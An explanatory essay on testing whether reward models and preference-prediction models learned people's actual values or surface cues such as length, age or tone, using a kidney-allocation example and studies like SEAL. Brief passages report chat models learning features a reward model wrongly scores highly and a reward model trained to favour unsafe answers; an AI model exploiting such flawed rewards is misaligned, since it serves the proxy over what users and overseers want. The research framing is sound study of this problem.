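# Designing choice tasks that show whether a model learned human values or surface cues

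## Why accurate predictions do not show that a model learned the reasons

Developers often teach an AI system what people value by training it to predict people's picks in a large collection of choice tasks, which are questions that ask a person to pick between two or more described options. A model that predicts these picks well may have learned the underlying value, which is the consideration that moved people to choose as they did, or only a surface cue, which is a feature that predicts the choices in the training data but was not the reason for them. For example, someone who prefers the more informative of two chatbot answers will usually pick the longer one too, so a model that has learned only to count words will predict most of that person's picks. It will be wrong when the shorter answer is more informative, but an evaluator who tests it on choices like those in the training data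 will seldom see this error.

### The models at issue

The most common case is the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and scores the response's quality with a single number. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) describes it as a proxy for a human utility function that is itself inconsistent and often inaccessible. Developers fit the reward model to human comparisons and then train a chat model to write responses that score highly, so the chat model also learns to produce any features that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

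Some developers do not use a separate scorer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model itself on the same comparisons, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Those probabilities then serve as the score. The same question arises for a model trained this way, although it does not output a separate score to inspect.

Researchers build other models to study human decisions themselves. The best known is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues made by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 on behaviour from 160 psychology experiments. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur matched human behaviour better than its base model and existing cognitive models did, including on tasks absent from its training data. Psychologists have begun to use it in place of participants. In *Sparks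 of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), an automated system designs experiments, runs them on Centaur and revises its theories based on the simulated answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026) lists other models tuned to simulate behaviour or predict survey responses. If such a model predicts from surface cues, psychologists who base theories on its answers may wrongly explain why people choose as they do.

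### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 that turns scores into choice probabilities. Write $r(A)$ for the score of option A and $r(B)$ for that of option B. The probability that a person picks A is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When two options have equal scores, the rule gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73.1%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88.1%, so the rule allows for people sometimes choosing the lower-scoring option. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable by minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over all pairs. This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. *From Approximation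 to Emergence* (2026) recommends the rule because it provides a simple loss, and explicitly does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic.

The rule uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and no set of choices can fix the absolute level. That ambiguity is harmless. A more serious limitation is that the training objective contains only the label for which option won, not which of its features decided the choice, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out. The model has to infer the deciding features from regularities across many pairs, and a cue that accompanies the reason is one of those regularities.

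### What held-out accuracy measures

Evaluators usually check a trained model by measuring its held-out accuracy. They set aside a random part of the choices before training, then measure the share of these that the trained model predicts correctly. This can detect a model that has only memorized its training examples, but it does little to detect one that relies on a surface cue, because a random split leaves the cue about as predictive in the test part as in the training part. If longer answers won 80% of the time in the training part, they will win about 80% of the time in the test part.

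In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many models with equally strong held-out performance. They retrained models for medical imaging, language processing and other uses, changing only arbitrary settings such as the random seed, and found that models with matching held-out scores behaved differently under stress tests. They distinguish this from a worse situation, in which relying on a surface cue raises held-out accuracy. One of their examples is a skin lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, which may draw on facts missing from the photograph, so a developer who picks the most accurate model on held-out data will pick one that uses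 the ink.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports examples from preference learning with simulated robots. The learned rewards scored 93% to 98% on held-out comparisons, but the robots still failed badly when trained on them.

A reason and a cue differ in how preferences respond when one changes and the other stays fixed. If an answer is padded with empty sentences, a person who wants information will not like it better, even if longer answers were often more informative in the past. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) describe reward modelling in these causal terms in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. A robust reward model has to predict how preferences would change if a response's features were altered, but the data contain only the choices people made between the pairs they happened to see.

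A pair of options can therefore be an agreement pair, in which the underlying value and the surface cue favour the same option, or a conflict pair, in which they favour different options. The benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) contains both kinds. Style favours the correct response in its Easy split and the incorrect one in its Hard split, so a model that relies on style does well on the first and badly on the second, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains. The leading reward models at the time struggled to beat chance on the benchmark when style interfered.

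### An invented example: two patients and one kidney

In an invented example, people read descriptions of two patients and choose which one gets a donated kidney. One patient would gain 10 years of life from it and the other 20. The people choosing care only about years of life gained, and a 10-year difference adds 2 to the score of the patient who would gain more. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they pick that patient with probability $\sigma(2) = 1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or 88.1%, and the other patient 11.9% of the time.

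The descriptions also give the patients' ages. In 95% of the training pairs, the patient who gains more is also younger. These are the agreement pairs, and the other 5% are conflict pairs.

Now compare two models. One has learned life-years and always predicts the patient who gains more. It is right whenever people follow their own usual preference, which is 88.1% of the time in every kind of pair, and no model can do better on choices this noisy. The other has learned only youth and always predicts the younger patient. On agreement pairs that is the same prediction, so it is right 88.1% of the time. On conflict pairs it names the patient who gains less, whom people pick 11.9% of the time. Its held-out accuracy is the weighted average:

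$$0.95 \times 88.1\% + 0.05 \times 11.9\% = 83.7\% + 0.6\% = 84.3\%$$

| Kind of pair | Share of held-out pairs | Accuracy of the model that learned life-years | Accuracy of the model that learned youth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Conflict | 5% | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| All pairs | 100% | 88.1% | 84.3% |

On 1,000 held-out pairs, the first model would predict about 881 correctly and the second about 843. The two models make identical predictions on 950 of those pairs, so the whole gap comes from the 50 conflict pairs, where the first gets about 44 right and the second about 6. The gap is proportional to the share of conflict pairs. If they made up 1% of the data, the gap would be less than one percentage point.

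In practice, an evaluator has less information than the table gives. There is usually only one model to test, and nobody knows that the ceiling is 88.1%, so a score of 84.3% looks like a good model of somewhat noisy people. Checking whether the model's predicted probabilities are accurate would not help either. A youth-only model fitted to these data would give the younger patient an 84.3% chance of being chosen in every pair, and people do pick the younger patient 84.3% of the time.

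### When value and cue never part

Suppose next that the correlation reaches 100%, so that the patient who gains more is the younger one in every training pair. Let the model use both attributes, with a weight $w_L$ on life-years and a weight $w_Y$ on youth. Let $d_L$ be +1 if patient A gains more and −1 if B does, and let $d_Y$ be +1 if A is younger and −1 if B is. The difference between the two scores is

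$$r(A) - r(B) = w_L d_L + w_Y d_Y$$

The people in the example have $w_L = 2$ and $w_Y = 0$. But in these data $d_L$ and $d_Y$ are always equal, so the difference collapses to $(w_L + w_Y)\,d_L$. If people chose the patient who gains more in $k$ of $n$ pairs, the likelihood of the data is

$$\sigma(w_L + w_Y)^k \, \big(1 - \sigma(w_L + w_Y)\big)^{n-k}$$

The likelihood depends on the two weights only through their sum. It is highest where $\sigma(w_L + w_Y)$ equals $k/n$, which puts the sum close to 2 but does not determine either weight. Weights of 2 and 0 fit the data as well as 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3.

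On a conflict pair the difference in scores is $w_L - w_Y$, so these equally good fits make different predictions. The probability of choosing the patient who gains more is 88.1% for weights of 2 and 0, 50% for 1 and 1, and 11.9% for 0 and 2. Software will still return a single pair of weights. A common penalty on large weights, for instance, splits the total evenly because $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $2^2 + 0^2$. The even split comes from the penalty, so it is not evidence about the people.

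Econometricians call this a failure of identification. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, explains the term by asking whether we would know a parameter if we knew the whole population from which the data come. Here we would not. A million more pairs of the same kind would give us the sum of the weights to several decimal places but would not show how that sum is divided. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, separates this question from statistical inference, which concerns the added uncertainty from having a finite sample. He compares the identification problem to watching a person and a mirror image move together. However many movements an observer records, they cannot tell which causes the other without knowing something about optics.

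At 95% agreement, about 500 of 10,000 pairs would be conflict pairs, and these are enough in principle to identify the two weights. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly say that nobody can disentangle perfectly correlated factors, while disentangling strongly but imperfectly correlated ones is a statistical problem that requires a lot of data. To measure how hard that problem can be, they took chatbot responses scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, generated preferences from a fixed weighting of the two scores, and varied the correlation between the scores in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on new pairs like those in training, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where the correlation was negative. Both attributes were real reasons for the preferences in this experiment, so the problem can arise without a worthless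 cue.

More data of the same kind may not stop a large network from relying on a cue, even when the cue is imperfectly correlated with the value. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models tend to memorise the training pairs that violate a simple heuristic such as "longer is better" and apply the heuristic to new pairs. A network could likewise memorise the 5% of kidney pairs in which value and cue conflict, and still follow the cue on new pairs. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) proved that, under a linear approximation to DPO training, a model will generally keep some weight on cues even with unlimited data. The theorem does not apply to the kidney example, where the fitted equation has the same form as the rule behind the choices, but their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. *Tie training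 can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a plain account of the same work, reports that a neural network's accuracy with the correlations reversed stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Evaluators would do better to collect pairs in which value and cue conflict more often.

### Which attribute is the cue?

The example stipulates that people care about life-years, but a real evaluator can't assume this. Some people think a younger patient has a stronger claim to a kidney because that patient has had less of life so far, whatever the expected gain. For them, youth is the reason and life-years are the cue. If the younger patient always stands to gain more life-years, these people make the same choices as people who count years gained, and the data don't show which attribute is the superficial one. Giving people conflict pairs would show which attribute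 moves them, but not whether a model ought to follow it. Moya and colleagues call a feature spurious because it should not determine the model's behaviour, and they allow that it may well sway the people who label the data.

People may also differ in what they value. Suppose half of them go only by life-years and half only by youth, each with a weight of 2. Together, they pick the patient who gains more in 88.1% of agreement pairs and 50% of conflict pairs. A population in which everyone gives each attribute a weight of 1 produces the same percentages, so an evaluator with only one choice from each person could not tell the two populations apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that when people's preferences differ, pairwise choices alone do not identify how those preferences are distributed, and rankings of three or more options are needed.

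## Deciding which considerations count as reasons

Before evaluators can test whether a model learned people's reasons, they need evidence of what those reasons are. They can ask people to explain their choices, ask which features matter, record which information people look at, or repeat a question on another day. Overlapping groups of researchers, many at Duke University, have tried several of these methods on kidney allocation, so it is a good case for comparing them.

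### What people say when they explain a choice

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. They first asked which facts about a patient should and should not count, then went through a list of further features. After that, they showed each person three pairs of patients and asked which patient in each pair should get the kidney and why.

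Almost every interviewee brought up age without prompting. Eight used it as a proxy for life expectancy, which makes age a cue by their own account. For them, age should stop mattering once the description gives the years a patient would gain. Others worried that considering age at all would be discriminatory. The pairs in the interviews listed years gained but not age, so the answers could not show whether age stops mattering when years gained are given.

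A single feature can also stand for several reasons. Most people thought time on the waiting list should count, but some saw a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some were thinking of the years spent suffering on dialysis, and some thought it fair to treat the longest-waiting patients first. The interviewers had mentioned that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average, and four people counted waiting time only once it reached that range. These people would see no relevant difference between a patient who has waited one year and a patient who has waited four, while someone who thinks the longest-waiting should go first would favour the second. "Waiting time matters" is therefore too vague to determine how a model should choose between these patients.

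People also combined features in different ways. Half used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependents, and one explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent. Two counted children only if the children or the patient were young. Some people decided by the most important feature, while others added up points. The standard linear model, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the differences, cannot represent many of these rules. For example, it has to treat the difference between two dependents and one the same as the difference between one and none.

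The interviews also showed that people's answers about which features matter are not always reliable. Four people changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their judgements, and six were unsure of their judgements. One had said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then began weighing them as a sign of quality of life. A questionnaire at the start would have recorded working hours as irrelevant. When the interviewers later described five decision strategies, many people chose "assign weights to features" as the closest match, but they could only say which weights were larger. They also often confused how they had decided with what they thought the policy should be. The interviewers may have encouraged this by asking them to imagine helping a hospital committee write its rules.

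### Whether people know their own reasons

Some psychologists would give these explanations little weight and treat choices as better evidence. In a 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what influences them and construct a plausible explanation afterwards. Someone who picks the younger patient out of sympathy might sincerely cite life-years, because that sounds like a better reason. An evaluator who believed the explanation would then fault a model for favoring younger patients, even though the person had chosen the patient for being young.

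In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can accurately report how they make choices. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which shortcuts they had used. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. After reading a description of the homes task, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44.

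People might have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose. To check this, the researchers paid other participants to infer someone's weights from that person's choices. The observers' correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so people seem to have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% named their whole method correctly, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

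This is good evidence against dismissing self-reports, though it may not fully apply to choices about who gets a kidney. The participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and few people feel pressure to give a respectable reason for liking a large kitchen. The check also relied on the researchers deliberately varying the attributes, so it would not work on data where youth and life-years always go together. Evaluators can sensibly use stated reasons to identify candidate considerations, then test them with choices that separate them.

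### Watching what people look at

An evaluator can find out which facts people look at by tracking their eyes, or by hiding each fact behind a box that they have to open. If someone never looks at the patients' ages, the stated ages cannot have affected that choice. Looking at a fact does not show that it affected the choice, because people also look at facts and then dismiss them.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) gives an example from search engines, where people tend to click on results near the top of the page even when better ones are lower down. Psychological research on browsing suggested that people stop at the first result that seems good enough, and eye-tracking studies measured the effect. Search companies could then correct for position instead of treating every click as a judgement of quality. The eye-tracking data identified position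 as a cue but did not show what searchers wanted from a page.

### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. Each person saw 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make these pairs harder to recognise. They analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, individuals gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer around 10% to 18% of the time. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to a repeated pair.

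Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency. In the second study, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one controversial pair). They were also less consistent when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients similar priority, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

Repeating questions can also show whether people are undecided or disagree with each other. In one pair from the second study, patient A received 52.9% of all choices, but individuals gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time. If they had all been choosing almost at random, that figure would have been around 60%, rather than 50%, because the measure counts whichever answer each person happened to give more often. Most of the even split therefore came from lasting disagreement.

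The same method resolves a problem from the invented kidney example, where one choice per person could not distinguish a population split between life-years and youth from one in which everyone weighs both equally. If a person gives their usual answer with probability $p$, two independent answers from that person match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

In the split population, $p$ is 88.1% on a conflict pair, so two answers match 79% of the time. If everyone weighs both attributes equally, $p$ is 50% and two answers match half the time.

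These figures belong to the human baseline, which is how people answer the test items given to the model. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a pair 86% of the time and departs from it at random. The highest accuracy any model can expect is then 86%, but two of the person's own answers to the same pair will match only 76% of the time. An evaluator who compared a model's 80% accuracy with that 76% might conclude that the model could not improve, although it was still six points below the ceiling.

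A person can answer consistently without having a good reason, for example by always favouring the younger patient out of unexamined sympathy. Inconsistency can also have more than one explanation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version of the study, in which 404 people completed three to five sessions and changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time. Some relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier choices the better guide, or they may have worked out what they cared about, which would favour the later ones. The researchers conclude that telling these explanations apart requires evidence about people's reasoning as well as their choices.

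They also found that models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent, depending on the type of model. A high error rate on the least consistent people is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a surface cue.

### Fitting a model of how people decide

Another option is to fit different models of the decision process and see which predicts best. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, a follow-up to the interviews. Their model works in two stages. It first transforms each feature with a learned rule, such as a threshold, and then adds up the results for each patient and compares the totals. In its simplest form, with $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the two patients' values on feature $i$, the model is

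$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \big[h_i(a_i) - h_i(b_i)\big]\Big)$$

If every rule $h_i$ is a straight line, this is the usual linear model. If the rule for dependents jumps at the first dependent and then stays flat, the model counts only whether a patient has dependents. A fuller version lets the rule for one feature depend on the value of another.

The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 15 and 40 people from the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, training on 70% of a person's choices and testing on the rest. They also simulated five decision-makers who followed rules like those from the interviews. They compared their model with ten others, including these three:

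| Model | 15 people, first study | 40 people, second study | 5 simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model predicted real people's choices almost no better than logistic regression, which has no thresholds. In the two-stage model of one participant, life gained mattered only when a patient had no dependents, and going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two. Logistic regression showed neither pattern, yet it predicted 76% of that person's choices against 78% for the two-stage model, each with a standard deviation of 4 or 5 points. Two different accounts of someone's reasons can therefore fit their choices about equally well. The two-stage account is more plausible given what people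 said in the interviews, but an evaluator should still test it on pairs where the two accounts predict different choices.

### The inversion problem

Even an accurate account of what influenced people's choices may not describe what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "inversion problem" for the problem of inferring a mental state from data that record only behaviour. They imagine a smart pantry that learns what to order from what its owner eats. The owner likes to keep a few small bags of Doritos in the house but will finish any bag within reach. The pantry orders more and larger bags, and the owner eats them. It predicts eating very well but makes the owner worse off, and more data on eating would not correct this.

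The paper defines preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, but it acknowledges that nobody can hope to measure these true preferences. Economists in the revealed-preference tradition, which goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938, would rather rely on behaviour.

In an audit of Facebook, for example, the algorithm that orders users' feeds, built from their past behaviour, ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race in the US or another religion in India. It did so even after the auditors accounted for users' interest in the content. When asked, users valued both groups' posts about equally. A sceptic could reply that few people will tell a researcher that they care less about friends of another race, so their clicks are better evidence of what they value. Two other findings suggest that the bias comes from habit. Facebook's friend-suggestion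 algorithm, which draws on more deliberate choices, did not show the same pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version of the task. But people may also try to look unbiased when they choose slowly, so these findings do not fully answer the sceptic.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing quick behaviour, such as clicking, with slower behaviour, such as reading an article to the end. They also suggest using small surveys to learn where behaviour departs from considered preferences, then applying the results to much larger datasets. For choice tasks, an evaluator could give the same conflict pairs to two groups, one under time pressure and the other with unlimited time and asked to explain each answer. If the cue influences the second group less, habit or haste probably accounts for part of its effect.

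### Predicting people or advising them

Using people as the standard therefore brings in their own responses to surface cues. Baseball umpires are a simple example because a rulebook defines the correct call. The rulebook strike zone is a rectangle, but the zone umpires call is closer to an oval. A model should reproduce the oval if it is built to predict umpires' calls, and the rectangle if it is built to call pitches correctly.

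Kidney allocation has no such rulebook for settling moral disagreements, but the same choice arises. Cousins and colleagues assume that the order in which two patients appear makes no difference. Most people would want to decide that way, but if some favour the patient on the left, a model with this assumption cannot predict it. The researchers ask whether such models match the process people use or an idealised version of it. They suggest that predicting behaviour may be enough for an online recommender, but that medicine and criminal sentencing call for more. Some interviewees wanted the idealised version because they suspected themselves of bias and hoped that an AI would be more objective. For instance, some suspected that being parents biased them towards patients with children.

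Suppose people say that only life-years should count, but when one patient would gain more life-years and the other is younger, they choose the one who gains more only 70% of the time. A model that gives that patient a 70% chance in such pairs matches the human baseline, so it predicts these people's choices well, but it advises them poorly by their own stated principle. Always recommending the patient who gains more would follow the principle and make the model's predictions less accurate. The same distinction between predicting and advising applies to language models that choose between kidney patients and to reward models that score rewritten responses.

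The evaluator has to decide which kind of model to test for before seeing any results, since otherwise either result could be counted as a success. When testing an adviser, the evaluator also has to justify excluding any consideration that influenced people's choices. The choice data cannot justify this, so the evaluator should openly state another basis, such as what the same people say after reflection or a policy that someone with authority has adopted.

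### Writing down the target

A written target should be specific enough that two people can apply it separately and get the same answers. To check this, an evaluator can give it to two colleagues along with a dozen conflict pairs and ask each of them to mark what the model should do. Where they disagree, the evaluator should make the target more precise or drop that kind of pair from the test. For the invented kidney example, the target might read:

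| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Whose choices are these? | Members of the public who answered the training survey |
| What is the reason, and in what form? | Years of life gained, with every extra year counting |
| What is only a cue? | Age, which should make no difference once the years gained are known |
| What is the evidence? | Interviews, plus repeated conflict pairs answered without a time limit |
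| Is the model a predictor or an adviser? | An adviser |
| What should it do in a conflict pair? | Choose the patient who gains more years, even if that patient is older |
| Which pairs have no right answer? | Pairs in which both patients gain the same number of years |

If the model were meant to predict people's choices, the entry for conflict pairs would instead give the share of people who chose each patient. Pairs with equal gains would stay in the test because the model would still have to predict people's choices in them.

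## Finding the cues in the training choices

A conflict pair sets the value against a particular cue, so the evaluator needs a list of rival cues before writing any test items. The list is hard to draw up because options usually differ in many ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, and nobody would guess that the student chose Brown because it comes earlier in the alphabet. A model fitted only to choices lacks the common sense to rule out the alphabetical explanation.

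Evaluators can look for cues in the human choices, which show what a model could have learned, or in the trained model's scores, which show what it seems to have learned. The methods below start with the one that needs the fewest resources.

### Counting

For kidney patients, the evaluator only has to tabulate the data. In the invented example, people chose the younger patient in 84.3% of pairs, almost as often as they chose the patient who would gain more years (88.1%), so the evaluator lists youth as a possible cue.

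Chatbot responses need labels before anyone can count their features. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label 19 features in 160,800 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset meant to teach models to be helpful and harmless. Two were the targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoiler" features that a model might learn by accident, such as eloquence or a positive tone. The researchers picked the spoilers by reading the data and trying out labels, and they acknowledge that this was not a systematic search.

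*SEAL* (2024), an earlier version, reports in its appendices that 32.4% of chosen responses were eloquent, against 26.6% of rejected ones. The gap of 5.8 points is the share of pairs in which only the chosen response was eloquent, minus the share in which only the rejected one was. The same gap would result if those shares were 5.8% and 0%, with the eloquent response chosen every time the two differed, or 30% and 24.2%, with it chosen only 55% of the time. It is therefore better to count the pairs in which exactly one option has the feature and report how often that option was chosen.

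### Regressing scores on features

Counting takes one feature at a time. If eloquent responses also tend to be more helpful, eloquence will get credit for helpfulness. A regression estimates the contribution of all the labelled features together. Revel and colleagues fitted this equation to a reward model's scores:

$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau \, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $r(t_i)$ is the score of a response in pair $i$, and $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the response has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. $\alpha_i$ accounts for whatever the two responses share, such as the prompt, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the score that the features don't explain. The weight $\beta_\tau$ is the estimated difference in score between a response with the feature and one without it, when their other labels are the same.

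The researchers applied the equation to two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both were trained on three other datasets, but only the second was also trained on the 160,800 pairs. The table combines the counts with the weights for six of the features.

| Feature | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Weight before training on the pairs | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
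| Harmless | 94.2% | 89.5% | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 78.2% | 70.3% | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 32.4% | 26.6% | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Refuses the request | 4.8% | 4.8% | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Coherent | 87.3% | 79.8% | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Honest | 96.3% | 93.5% | −0.26 | −0.17 |

Training on the pairs clearly changed how the model scored harmlessness. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a lead of 2.09 gives the harmless response an 89% chance of winning. The weight on eloquence fell, but a lead of 0.81 still gives the eloquent response a 69% chance. Because that weight was higher before this training, it probably came from the earlier datasets. An evaluator who searches only the most recent training data could miss such a cue.

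The second model agreed with people on 74% of the pairs, up from 57% for the first, and disagreed on 26%. On 8% of the pairs, only the first model agreed with people. The 26% is not the share of choices spoiled by surface cues, because many of the human choices may have been close to arbitrary. GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured neither response in 73% of pairs, and when the researchers read pairs themselves, they often could not tell the responses apart. Where the labels did favour one response, they matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs where both reward models agreed with people, but in only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed.

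### Why the weights are not causes

The weights for coherence and honesty after training are negative, although both features are more common in chosen responses. The model probably does not penalise honesty itself. Most honest responses are also harmless and coherent, so the weight on honesty depends on the few responses that have only some of these labels, and those may be unusual in other ways.

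A missing feature can distort the weights even more. Suppose the kidney data recorded the patients' ages but not the years they would gain. A logistic regression of people's choices on youth alone would give youth a weight of 1.68. Adding years gained would reduce that weight to zero and give years gained a weight of 2. The evaluator could not tell from the first regression that a feature was missing. This could affect *SEAL*, whose 19 features do not include length. If eloquent responses tend to be longer, some of the weight on eloquence may be due to length.

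The labels are another source of error. When Revel and colleagues had two smaller language models label 1% of the data, the labels largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's on harmlessness and coherence but were sometimes entirely uncorrelated with them on eloquence and tone. The weight of 0.81 therefore applies to text that GPT-4 Turbo labels eloquent, and the reward model might respond differently to test items written to another standard of eloquence.

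Testing whether a feature affects the score, rather than just correlating with it, requires changing the feature and seeing whether the score changes. Revel and colleagues did this on a small scale by having a language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. Agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. New errors were more likely when the rewording made the chosen response less positive in tone or the rejected one more positive, while changes in eloquence had no clear effect. The case for including tone on the list is therefore stronger than its regression weight alone would suggest.

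### Discovering features nobody listed

A regression can only weigh features that someone thought to label. One way to find other features is to ask a language model. Wojtowicz and colleagues gave a model pairs of options, asked for reasons to choose each one, and condensed the answers into a short list of dimensions. For moral dilemmas, one dimension ran from public to private actions. The method needs no data on human choices and would work for decisions about kidney patients as well as chatbots. But because it relies on sensible reasons, it is better at finding candidate values than surface cues such as alphabetical order, which it would be unlikely to propose.

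*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what an evaluator needs because it starts from the choices. The researchers show a language model a pair of responses and the human choice, and ask for principles that would explain it. They group similar principles, keep one from each group, and test how often each one picks the response that people picked. Some of the surviving principles were plainly cues, such as "Select the response that provides a numbered list format", which agreed with 62% to 73% of human choices in three datasets, counting only the pairs to which it applied. The researchers caution that people may never have used these principles when choosing, and that quite different sets of principles may fit the choices equally well.

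*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) finds recurring differences between paired responses without asking a language model to guess what matters. The researchers start with embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They subtract the embedding of response B from that of response A, which describes how the two differ in numbers that people can't interpret. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network converts each difference into a short list of features, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original difference from that list. Their version has 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. To rebuild thousands of differences from so few numbers, the network has to learn contrasts that recur across the dataset, such as one response using emojis and the other not.

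The features have no names at first. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the responses. A second model then applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results do not correlate with its actual values. About 20 of the 32 features usually survive. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each one relates to people's choices:

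$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

In this equation, $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, positive if A has more of it and negative if B does, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ keeps the effect of length from being attributed to features that merely accompany it.

Across seven datasets, the features recovered on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. That is a lot for about four active features per pair, but a list built this way will still be incomplete. In one dataset, some people had explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Features that predict choices but rarely appear in people's explanations are good candidates for cues.

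In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values and everyday advice, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of the people choosing described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers read the pairs of responses, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. People probably rejected these responses because the emphasis was irrelevant, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it.

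The method also showed that the same feature can count for a response in one dataset and against it in another. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be chosen in the Reddit data and less likely in the Anthropic data that Revel and colleagues used. In the Anthropic data, people disliked both evasive responses and responses that went along with violent or illegal requests. Such opposing preferences may explain why refusals were equally common among chosen and rejected responses in the *SEAL* counts. A feature with no overall effect can still be a cue for one kind of prompt, so evaluators should repeat the count within each kind.

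Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that any of these features caused people's choices, but point out that a model can learn a feature either way. They tested this for refusals on LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots. Responses that refused a request were 31 points less likely to win, often because users preferred an unsafe answer. The researchers trained one reward model on the original choices and others after reversing up to 1,000 of the choices in which this feature was strongest. Accuracy on a separate safety test, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Only the labels had changed, so this is good evidence that those choices had taught the model to favour unsafe answers.

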